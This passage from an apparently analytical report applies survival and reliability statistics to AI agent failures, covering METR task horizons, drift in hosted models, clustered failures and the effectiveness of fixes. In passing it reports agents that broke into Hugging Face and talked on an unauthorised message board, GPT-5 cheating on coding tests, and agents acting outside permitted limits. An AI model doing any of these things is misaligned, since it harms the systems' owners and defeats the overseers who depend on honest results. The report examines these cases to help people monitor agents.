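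Ord had warned about this in a footnote in 2025. Zhao worked out how much can be inferred from a horizon curve if tasks differ in difficulty but share a hazard of the same shape. If a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 fits results from many different tasks, the shape within each task must be at least 0.6. It could also be 1 or 2 if the tasks differ more in difficulty. In one simulation, the fitted shape was 0.53 even though Zhao had given every task a constant hazard.

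If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. If it is more than a quarter, the hazard must be rising under Zhao's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on the boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs help because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, the agent succeeds on 54% of 90-minute tasks. If all these tasks were equally difficult, two independent runs of the same task would both succeed 29% of the time (54% squared). With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both succeed 40% of the time, because an easy task is likely to go well twice. The single-run curve is the same in both cases.

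The 40% is also the success rate for single runs on three-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard, two runs of an hour and a half face the same total risk as one run of three hours. This is true of every task, easy or hard, so it is also true of their average. An analyst can therefore plot how often two runs both succeed and see how much longer a task has to be for a single run to do equally badly:

- If the answer is twice as long, the hazard within tasks is constant.
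- If it is more than twice as long, the hazard falls, because two runs go through the dangerous early period twice and one long run goes through it only once.
- If it is less than twice as long, the hazard rises.

If the hazard follows a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k, the cumulative hazard doubles when a task is 2^(1/k) times as long. Zhao used this relationship to estimate 1/k from METR's data. The hazard falls as the task goes on if 1/k is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

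### What METR's repeated runs suggest

Zhao analysed two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The releases overlap, so they are not independent tests. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 in any of the analyses that Zhao treats as formal evidence. The data therefore do not show a falling hazard within tasks.

For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1:

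| Runs compared | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The estimate for GPT-5 from different batches in the earlier release was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At 0.30, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task that is only 23% longer.

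A rising hazard could explain this, but the calculation rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If a server problem affects a whole batch, the runs in it will agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing different batches removes this problem, but not problems that persist from one batch to the next. The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR was not more likely to repeat runs on certain tasks, such as hard long ones. Zhao's estimates also assume that METR's curve has the right form.

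The most doubtful assumption may be that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. If an agent finds some tasks impossible from the first minute and others easy throughout, repeated runs of the same task will mostly end the same way, however the hazard changes during the task. Zhao therefore leaves open whether the hazard rises or human time is just a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

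A separate benchmark gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks in four groups, from short to very long. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. If the very long tasks differed only in having more subtasks, their first subtasks should have been about as easy as those in the short tasks. However, their subtasks may also have been longer.

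The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, a constant hazard predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model succeeded on 22%. The same calculation for the average of all ten models predicts 34%, but the actual average was 50.5%, and on very long tasks it was 52.1%. Averaging strong and weak models slows the decline, much as combining easy and hard tasks does. Neither comparison can establish how the hazard changes during a run.

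### Making one task longer

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by lengthening a single, simple task and scoring every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

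The chance of an error at each turn also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. When the record had no errors, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

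Self-conditioning affects only what happens after the first mistake, so it cannot raise the hazard if the operator counts every mistake as a failure and stops the run at the first one. It matters more if the operator counts only severe failures, because small uncorrected errors can build up before a severe one occurs. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier record reduced the effect in models that do not reason first.

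In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts of a longer task separately. Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to (1) update a count, (2) copy a code and add two numbers, and (3) say whether the code had appeared before. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two computers.

The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps on either computer. Its error rate on copying and adding stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step on the first computer, although a moderate increase remains possible. The hazard for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model made its first recognition error in the first half of seven of the 20 runs, and in the second half of 12 of the remaining 13. An operator who had seen only the first 200 steps would have predicted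 a first error in about four of those 13 runs.

Part of this rise came from the task itself. The model often missed codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which could only happen late in the run. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so there was no sign of general deterioration. But it reported new codes as repeats once in the first half and 39 times in the second. Serval suggests that the model may confuse codes more as they accumulate, but the design cannot separate this from the effects of time or the length of the record.

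The text in the model's context could matter more than how long the model had been running. Adding irrelevant text before each step made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval changed one of the model's past counts by 10, and all 20 runs carried the error forward. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 returned to the correct count within two steps. An operator might therefore lower the risk of failure in a long run by having ordinary software track important facts and repeat them to the agent, though the software has to track them correctly.

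The hazard also varied greatly with model size. After step 173, the hazard for recognition errors was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. A hazard measured on one model therefore poorly predicts the hazard for another, even within the same family.

The type of task matters nearly as much, according to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested models on three families of step-by-step tasks at different lengths. The order of the families, from slowest to fastest decline, was fairly consistent across models. The paper warns that passing an 8-step test gives almost no information about how an agent will do 20 steps later. This can be a problem even if the hazard is constant, since an agent with a 2% chance of failure per step would complete 85% of 8-step tasks but only 52% of 32-step tasks.

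These experiments show that the hazard can rise within a task, at least for some models and some kinds of error. They used artificial tasks and mostly models that do not reason before answering, so they are weak evidence about how a current coding agent behaves eight hours into a task.

### Conversations under pressure

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before failing, can also measure the hazard at each turn of a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a question the model had answered correctly. The user then pushed back up to eight times, for example with emotional appeals or misleading claims, and the model was counted as failing when it first gave a wrong answer.

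The hazard rose sharply when one user message was very different from the previous one, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. More total change over the conversation seemed to lower the hazard, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models adapt. It may be another effect of looking at survivors. A conversation that fails in its second round has had little time to accumulate change, so the ones that last would have higher totals even if models did not adapt. They also report that conversations in the top quarter for total change failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

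Li and colleagues used one of their models to predict failures. In 140 test conversations, it gave a warning before 76% of the 88 failures and a false alarm in 19% of the other conversations. About 87% of the conversations with a warning went on to fail, a high figure because failures were common. If only one conversation in 1,000 failed and the model detected failures and raised false alarms at the same rates, about 0.4% of the conversations with a warning would fail.

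Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found a pattern closer to the early part of the bathtub curve. They gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The agents had 20 chances to give in, and the researchers recorded 84,540 runs with eight models.

Agents gave in on the first step in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. After the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. An operator who had tested only the first step and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted failure in 72% of runs.

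Some of this decline must come from combining different agents. Bogdanov and colleagues could classify the stated reasons for 13,780 failures, of which 4,545 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o-mini. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of giving in at each step by nearly nine, compared with acting as an adult. But the shape of the hazard also differed between models. It was almost flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. No single hazard curve would fit all eight models. Choosing between one marshmallow and two is also very different from the failures that most operators worry about.

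### From ordinary failures to severe ones

Nearly all this evidence concerns ordinary failures, such as a wrong total or an unfinished task. Severe failures may not become rarer when ordinary ones do, as with the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. They can even become more common, because an ordinary failure can end a run before the agent does serious damage.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a model for this. On each attempt at a task, the agent may finish it, stop safely or do something outside its permitted limits, and if none of these happens, it tries again. Let e be the chance per attempt of going outside the limits, and h the chance per attempt that the run ends for any of these reasons. If both are constant, the chance of going outside the limits within K attempts is:

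(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

Suppose e, the chance of a severe failure on each attempt, is 1 in 10,000, and the agent may make up to 100 attempts. If it finishes or stops safely on 10% of attempts, the chance of a severe failure is about 1 in 1,000 per run. If it does so on only 2% of attempts, the chance is about 1 in 230, because the agent makes more attempts on average. Training an agent to give up less often might therefore increase both its success rate and the number of severe failures.

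The chance of failure per attempt may also depend on how the task is going. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been working on a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. This ratio measures discussion of tasks, not break-ins or the hazard per attempt, but it suggests that an agent stuck on an impossible task deserves closer monitoring than its average failure rate implies.

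Letting agents refer a task to a human may help. Bouke cites an experiment with coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, in which GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it had this option. Published tests rarely include enough detail to estimate such effects for other agents. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke reviewed, 79 did not separate running out of attempts from other failures, and none reported all the information required to use the model.

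Operators can collect this information by logging how far into a run each failure happened and how many runs got that far. With only a few severe failures, they can detect only a very strong trend. Suppose all run-hours are divided into an earlier and a later half. If the hazard is constant, five out of five failures would fall in the later half about 3% of the time. Three out of three would do so 12.5% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

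The log also shows whether the record covers the runs the operator is planning. Suppose agents have worked for 10,000 hours with two severe failures. Only 300 of those hours came after the fourth hour of a run, and neither failure happened in them. The operator now wants to start ten runs of 24 hours each. If the hazard is constant, the chance of a severe failure is 4.7%. But 200 of the 240 planned hours come after the fourth hour, where the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure per 100 hours. The chance of a failure in those hours could therefore be as high as 86%. Shorter runs that each start afresh would keep the agents within the range that the record covers.

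## Failure rates that change and failures that cluster during deployment

An agent that starts each run afresh can still become riskier over the months, because its users, tools and model change between runs. The constant-rate formula, 1 − exp(−λW), does not account for these changes. It also assumes that failures are independent, but many AI failures come in bursts.

### Why the rate moves over calendar time

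Some causes act gradually, such as new customers bringing tasks that nobody tested or the documents a system relies on going out of date. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. In a system like that, the chance of failure grows each time the manufacturer revises a procedure, even if nobody changes the software.

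Other causes change the failure rate suddenly. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) uses "version drift" for cases where a provider updates or retunes a model and a previously stable workflow starts to produce different formats or call tools in a different order. A smooth curve fits a sudden change poorly, so it is better to calculate separate rates before and after any known change.

Attackers can cause a spike in failures, for instance when somebody publishes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Shaffer and Voicu attribute the falling hazard of published software flaws to attackers moving on to newer targets and defenders installing patches. The two also cite over 48,000 new flaws published in 2025 and a forecast of about 65,600 for 2026, with AI-assisted discovery as one of the main reasons for the growth. Total risk can therefore rise even as the risk from each flaw falls.

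Growing use also produces more failures, even if each use is as safe as before. Suppose a system handled 60 million queries in the past six months, with one expected failure. If either use or the failure rate per query doubles over the next six months while the other stays the same, the expected number of failures rises to two and the chance of at least one is 86%. Only a higher rate per query means something has gone wrong with the system or its inputs. Measuring the window in queries rather than months distinguishes the two cases.

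### Evidence that deployed models drift

There is good evidence that hosted models change without notice, but much less about what this does to the rate of severe failures.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses through which customers use a model) from 10 providers. The researchers requested a single token (a word or part of one) from each endpoint every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting models with published weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. One provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

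If every endpoint was monitored for four months, this is about 0.6 changes per endpoint per year, or a 25% chance of at least one change in six months. A change in the probabilities doesn't necessarily affect the failure rate, but it is a good reason to check whether the failure rate has changed.

A model's behavior may change during deployment even if its version name doesn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined 40 supposedly frozen models and found that only 8 kept a stable answer length. Answers from one version of GPT-4 got about 4% shorter each month over six and a half months. The analysis controlled for prompt length and whether the prompt was in English, but users may also have started asking different kinds of questions. Shorter answers also aren't failures, so these results don't show that the failure rate changed.

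If people's standards rise, a failure count based on complaints will rise even when the system is no worse. This could affect definitions like the one Tang and colleagues used, which counts a breakdown when the developer objects. An operator can check for this by mixing old transcripts with new ones and having the same people grade both.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about harmful behaviour. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. A rate from the first test would have predicted behaviour in the second period poorly, although two tests cannot show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

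Concern about drift goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. When they repeated the same questions to the same version, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Tests for drift need such a baseline to distinguish a change from ordinary randomness. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023 in which developers' forum posts revealed a change in GPT-4 about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert fired. It recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones, because a count of software errors would miss such a change.

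Drift can also improve a service for customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the first and last weeks of observation for several hosted models and found that some responded faster by the end. Such a change could put a failure rate measured per agent-hour out of date.

### Adding up a changing rate

In a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the operator replaces λW with Λ, the area under the rate curve over the window. The derivation is the same as for a constant rate, except that each short step has its own rate:

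P(at least one failure between t1 and t2) = 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ = ∫ λ(t) dt from t1 to t2

When rates are given by month, the expected number of failures over the whole period is the sum of the monthly rates. Suppose an operator expects 0.05 failures a month for the first two months, 0.1 a month for the next two, when a large customer joins, and 0.2 a month for the last two, when the agent gets access to new tools. The total is 0.7, so the chance of at least one failure is 50%. Using the first month's rate for all six months would give 26%.

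### The power-law process

An operator who expects a smooth trend but can't predict each month could use the power-law process. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page of its reliability handbook, gives the expected number of failures by time t as:

M(t) = a t^b

The rate at time t is abt^(b−1). It falls over time if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1 and rises if b is above 1. The current rate is b times the average rate so far, so a system with b = 0.5 now fails at half its average rate.

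Suppose the expected number of failures in the first six months is one. The expected total by the end of the year is then 2^b, so the next six months contribute 2^b − 1. The last column below also allows for uncertainty about the overall level of the rate after one observed failure. It uses the earlier predictive formula with a = 1/2 for the prior, but multiplies the exponent by b: 1 − (E/(E+W))^(b(k+1/2)).

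| Exponent, b | Expected failures in the next six months | Chance of at least one | Chance after averaging over the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 34% | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 1.83 | 84% | 79% |

As with Laplace's rule, the results depend on when the operator starts measuring time. If the operator restarts from zero for a new model, the chance of a failure in the first six months is 63% for all three exponents.

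The power-law process is easy to confuse with the Weibull curve that Ord used for failures within a task, because the time to the first failure in a power-law process follows a Weibull curve with shape b. But a Weibull curve describes something that fails once, so using it again for the second failure assumes that the system is as good as new after the first. In a power-law process, the system instead keeps ageing or improving along the same curve after each failure.

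Suppose the first failure comes at six months and b = 1.5. The power-law process gives an 84% chance of another failure in the next six months, while restarting the Weibull curve after the first failure gives 63%. Restarting a server after a failure doesn't make the model new, so the power-law process is usually the better description of an AI service. NIST advises against the common name "Weibull process" because it leads people to confuse the two models.

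### Testing for a trend

If the rate is constant, a failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, so the average failure time should be close to the midpoint. The Laplace test measures how far it is from there. For k failures in a record of length T:

U = (average failure time − T/2) / (T/√(12k))

If the rate is constant, U roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.96 is evidence that the rate is rising, and a value below −1.96 is evidence that it is falling. If the record stops at a failure, the operator leaves that failure out of both the average and k. The operator should measure time as cumulative exposure, such as total queries, because otherwise growing use will look like a rising rate.

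NIST gives the failure times of a prototype that ran for 1,500 hours while engineers fixed the cause of each failure. It failed ten times, after 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. NIST sees improvement in three plots of the data. The average failure time is 568 hours and the midpoint of the test is 750 hours, so U is −1.33. A system with a constant failure rate would produce a value at least that far from zero about 18% of the time.

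Another test, from a US military handbook, adds up ln(T/t) over all the failures and doubles the total. Under a constant rate, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For the prototype it is 37.2, and a constant rate would produce a result at least that extreme only about 2% of the time. The two tests disagree because they look for different trends. According to *trend_test*, a help page for a statistics package, the Laplace test is best at finding a rate that grows or shrinks by a fixed percentage per unit of time, and the military test is best at finding a power law. The failure at 5 hours contributes almost a third of the military test's total. An operator should choose a test before seeing the data, since running both and reporting the more convenient result would exaggerate the evidence.

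Even ten failures can leave it unclear whether the failure rate is changing, and two or three will almost never show it. If the true exponent is 1.5, an exact version of the Laplace test would detect the rise about 5% of the time with two failures and 7% with three. The operator would need about 60 failures for an 80% chance of detecting it, even though this trend raises the chance of a repeat from 63% to 84%.

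Estimating b directly is no better. The usual estimate is k divided by the sum of ln(T/t). With a single failure in a six-month record, the estimate is 0.56 if the failure came after one month, 1.4 if it came after three and 5.5 if it came after five. The timing of one random event would decide whether the system appears to be improving or rapidly getting worse.

Standard software can hide this problem. The *ROCOF* documentation for the Python library reliability describes running the Laplace test first and fitting a power law only if the trend is significant. With three failures, that procedure will nearly always return a constant rate. In *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, Lindqvist (2014) works through an example with six failures from three systems and gets a p-value of 0.58, far from significant. Minitab's *What is a trend test?* recommends the constant-rate model in such cases because it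 is simpler, but notes that a power law may still be appropriate. Simplicity is a reasonable tie-breaker for describing a past record, but a weaker reason to ignore a possible rise in the failure rate when deciding whether to keep an agent running.

A Poisson regression is useful when the operator has counts by month and the amount of use varies. If month t has exposure x, the model is:

Expected failures in month t = x × exp(α + βt)

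Statistical software fits α and β with the logarithm of x as an "offset", a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The offset makes expected failures proportional to use, so β measures only the change in the failure rate per mile or per query. The regression can also include a term for each software version, although estimating each extra term requires more failures.

### Reporting scenarios instead of a trend

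When the data can't identify a trend, the operator can use a short table to report the chance of a repeat under a few named assumptions. For one failure in the past six months, the power-law calculation above gives 41% if the system is improving, 65% if it is stable and 79% if it is getting worse. If use is about to double and the failure rate per use is stable, the same formula gives 1 − (1/3)^1.5, or 81%.

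Each scenario needs a reason. A maintenance assistant whose manuals are going out of date belongs in the worsening case. A chatbot in its first weeks may belong in the improving case if engineers are correcting problems as they appear. If a decision needs a single figure, the operator can weight the scenarios. Weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on improving, stable and worsening give a combined chance of 62%, almost the same as the constant-rate answer. The separate figures are still worth reporting, because someone who would stop the agent at 75% needs to know that one plausible scenario exceeds that threshold.

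### The California disengagements

Driverless-car tests in California produced enough events to estimate trends. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They fitted the Poisson regression above to each company separately, with monthly mileage as the offset.

They also checked for overdispersion, which means that the monthly counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. For each month, they divided the squared difference between the actual and fitted counts by the fitted count. They then divided the sum of these values by the number of months minus the number of fitted terms. The result, φ, should be close to 1 for a Poisson process.

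| Company | Disengagements | φ | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.4% |

The estimated slope β for Waymo is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 in an ordinary Poisson regression. The slope is nearly two standard errors below zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. Because φ is 2.03, Pan and colleagues multiply the standard error by √2.03, which raises it to 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, which can easily happen by chance. Waymo's 224 disengagements carry about as much information as 110 independent ones.

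Waymo may still have improved, since the interval allows for anything from a 70% fall in the rate over the two years to a 27% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same events, reached a more favourable conclusion. It modelled each vehicle separately and found that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles. But a flexible curve that could bend up and down fitted Waymo's record much better than any of the paper's smooth curves, even after a penalty for its complexity. We would expect this if the rate rose and fell from month to month rather than declining steadily.

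Min and colleagues also looked for vehicles that were persistently worse than others and found no sign of them. Waymo's extra variation therefore probably came from something that affected much of the fleet at once. Pan and colleagues suggest changes in routes or in the fleet's make-up, among other possibilities.

The steep decline in Pony AI's disengagement rate is statistically clear, but it may reflect two cars more than the software in the rest of the fleet. Min and colleagues report that those two cars drove very few miles but had all of the company's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days, which made the starting rate high. Zoox drove fewer than 100,000 miles in total, so its flat slope is weak evidence that nothing changed.

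### What clustering does to the chance of a repeat

Shared causes make failures cluster. AI systems are especially prone to this because thousands of users may depend on identical copies of one model. A bad update, for example, reaches all of them on the same day. Counting linked failures as one event removes the obvious clusters, but separate failures may still bunch together in months when the failure rate is high.

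The negative binomial distribution describes such counts. It assumes that the rate differs from one window to the next and that these differences follow a gamma distribution with shape r. A small r means large differences. If the average number of failures per window is m, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (r/(r+m))^r

The variance of the count is m + m²/r, whereas for a Poisson process it is just m. With an average of one failure per window and r = 0.5, the variance is 3, about the same overdispersion as in Pony AI's record. The two models then give:

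| Failures in the window | Poisson | Negative binomial, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 42% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 23% |
| At least 3 | 8.0% | 13% |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| At least 10 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 200 |

As with the fifteen software flaws, clustering lowers the chance of any failure but greatly raises the chance of many. The second column may reassure an operator who only wants to know whether there will be another failure, but it should not reassure someone who has to staff an incident team or buy insurance.

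Suppose a system fails 12 times in a year, with monthly counts of 0, 0, 4, 0, 1, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average is one failure a month, but only five of the 12 months (42%) had a failure. This matches the negative binomial prediction, while under a Poisson process we would expect seven or eight such months. The squared differences from the average add up to 32, and dividing by 11 gives φ = 2.9.

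The lower chance of a repeat applies only if the average number of failures is one. Clustering makes that average harder to estimate, since 12 failures with φ = 2.9 give only about as much information as four independent ones. An operator with one or two failures can't estimate φ and has to either use a value from milder failures or similar systems, or show the result for both columns.

The formula has the same form as the predictive probability for an unknown constant rate, which also averages over a gamma distribution. In that case, the distribution's spread represented the operator's uncertainty about the rate, which more data would reduce. Here the rate itself varies from window to window, so the spread remains however long the record gets.

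Identical copies also weaken safeguards. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of tasks, and a reviewer catches 90% of serious errors. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the agent's errors, a serious error gets through in 0.1% of tasks. But a reviewer that is another copy of the same model may tend to miss the errors the agent makes. If it misses 60% of them, a serious error gets through in 0.6% of tasks, six times as often. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that they fail independently. The operator should measure the reviewer on errors this agent has made, rather than on a general test set.

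### When one failure triggers another

In a negative binomial model, failures cluster because they share a cause, but one failure can also cause another. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* separates primary errors, which arise within one part of a system, from propagated errors, which result from bad input from another part. In a driverless car, for example, a noisy camera image can make the object detector miss another vehicle, and the car's map of its surroundings will then be wrong.

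Self-exciting models, also known as Hawkes processes, add this effect to the rate. Each failure raises the rate for a while, and the increase then fades:

λ(t) = λ0 + the sum over past failures of (n/τ) × exp(−s/τ)

Here λ0 is the background rate, s is the time since each past failure, n is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers, and τ is their average delay. If n is below 1, chains of failures eventually die out. Just after an isolated failure, the chance of another within W is:

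1 − exp(−λ0W − n(1 − exp(−W/τ)))

A recent failure affects the chance of another far more over a short period than over a long one. Suppose the background rate is one failure every six months, and each failure triggers 0.3 more on average, after an average delay of a week. The chance of a failure is about 4% in an ordinary week and 20% in the week after a failure. Two months later, the weekly chance is back to about 4%. Over the whole six months after the failure, the chance is 73%, compared with 63% without the triggering effect.

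Fitting these models requires data on many failures. Propagated errors aren't labeled, so the analyst has to infer from timing which errors triggered which, but a shared cause can produce the same bursts. In the simulation studies, researchers could inject errors and observe the results. Pan and colleagues note that nobody has published a long-term log of AI agents in real use with enough detail to estimate these effects.

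With only a few failures, the operator has to judge from how each one happened whether another has become more likely. Any new failure raises the estimated failure rate, even if the true rate is constant, because it is new evidence about a system the operator does not fully understand. It should raise the estimate for the coming days further if its cause is still present, such as a faulty update, or if it has left behind something that makes another failure more likely. For example, an attacker may have shared a working prompt, or a false entry may remain in an agent's memory and mislead it again.

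If the failure came from a rare coincidence that doesn't persist, such as the pedestrian being thrown into the path of the Cruise car, there is no reason to expect another within days. The operator can then use the ordinary formula, adding the new failure to the count. If the cause is unclear, it is safer to assume a higher rate for the first few days, when an attack or a bad update would be most likely to produce another failure and a pause would do little harm.

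## Estimating the chance of a repeat after a fix

Most operators change the system after a serious failure, so the rate they estimated applies to the old version, and the repaired version has almost no record. If the failure used to occur about once every six months, a month without one is only weak evidence that the fix worked, because the old version would have had an 85% chance of the same result. The operator therefore has to combine the old rate with a judgement about how well the fix worked.

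### Two models of a repair

A partial fix removes a fraction e of the failure rate and leaves (1 − e)λ. The fraction e is the fix effectiveness, and the repeat probability is:

P(at least one failure in W) = 1 − exp(−(1 − e)λW)

This model suits a fix that works on some triggers but not others, such as a filter that blocks four-fifths of the prompts that cause a failure.

An all-or-nothing fix removes the fault completely with probability q and otherwise does nothing:

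P(at least one failure in W) = (1 − q)(1 − exp(−λW))

This suits a fault with a single cause, which the engineers have either found or missed.

Suppose the operator expected one failure per window before the fix, and the chance q that the fix works completely is 0.8. The repeat probability is 0.2 × 63.2%, or 12.6%. A partial fix that prevents 80% of failures (e = 0.8) leaves the same average of 0.2 failures per window, but its repeat probability is 18.1%. The all-or-nothing fix has the lower repeat probability because all its failures occur in the one case in five where the fix did nothing, and several of them can occur in the same window.

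The models differ more in how much a clean window, one without a failure, changes the estimate. The prior probability that the fix is useless was 20%, and a useless fix has a 36.8% chance of a clean window, so the probability of both is 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. The prior probability that the fix works was 80%, and a working fix always gives a clean window. After one clean window, the chance that the fix is useless is 0.074/(0.8 + 0.074), or 8.4%, and the chance of a repeat in the next window is 8.4% × 63.2%, or 5.3%.

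| Since the fix | All-or-nothing, q = 0.8 | Partial, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No record yet | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| One clean window | 5.3% | 18.1% |
| Two clean windows | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| Three clean windows | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| Another failure from the same fault | 63.2% | 18.1% |

The right-hand column does not change because the calculation assumes that e is known. In practice, an operator would assign some probability to each of several values of e. With a 60% chance that the fix removed all of the failure rate, a 30% chance that it removed 70% of it and a 10% chance that it removed none, the repeat probability starts at 14.1% and falls to 9.4% after one clean window.

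Uncertainty about the old rate has a modest effect on these estimates. If that rate came from a single failure in a record as long as the window, the predictive formula with a = 1/2 raises the 12.6% estimate to 12.9%. It lowers the estimate after a clean window from 5.3% to 3.7%, because a clean window is also evidence that the old rate was lower than it looked.

For rare failures, a clean window provides almost no evidence about whether the fix worked. If the operator expected only 0.01 failures per window before the fix, one clean window lowers the chance that the fix is useless from 20% to 19.8%. A year after the repair, the operator's estimate of q will be almost the same as it was on the day of the repair.

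### Where values of e and q come from

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to released operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect. This gives a starting value for q of about 0.75 to 0.85. Some of the incorrect fixes left part of the original bug in place, and others added a new one.

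Defence engineers call e the "fix effectiveness factor". The US military handbook on reliability growth, MIL-HDBK-189, uses it to predict how much more reliable a weapon or vehicle will be after a round of testing and repairs. Engineers usually set the factor for each type of failure by judgement, and an average of about 0.7 is common.

Neither figure comes from AI systems, and there is reason to expect fixes to work less well there. Extra training on the prompt that caused a failure may correct the model's response to that prompt but not to reworded versions of it. Angell and colleagues' rewording tests show that a model can respond very differently to two versions of the same request.

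An operator's own record of fixes is a better guide once it is long enough. If 8 of the last 10 fixes held, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, that the next one will hold. A fix should count as having held only if the operator watched long enough that a failure would have been expected without it.

Tests can narrow e further if the engineers can reproduce the failure. Suppose the old version failed in half of a set of reconstructed situations, and the new version passes 60 out of 60. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the new version's failure rate in those situations, so e is at least 0.9 for triggers like the ones in the test. But e could be zero for a trigger that the engineers didn't think to reconstruct.

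### When the fix brings a new fault

A repair is also a change, and any change can break something. Let r be the chance that the fix introduces a new fault of the same severity, and ν the rate at which that fault causes failures. For an all-or-nothing fix:

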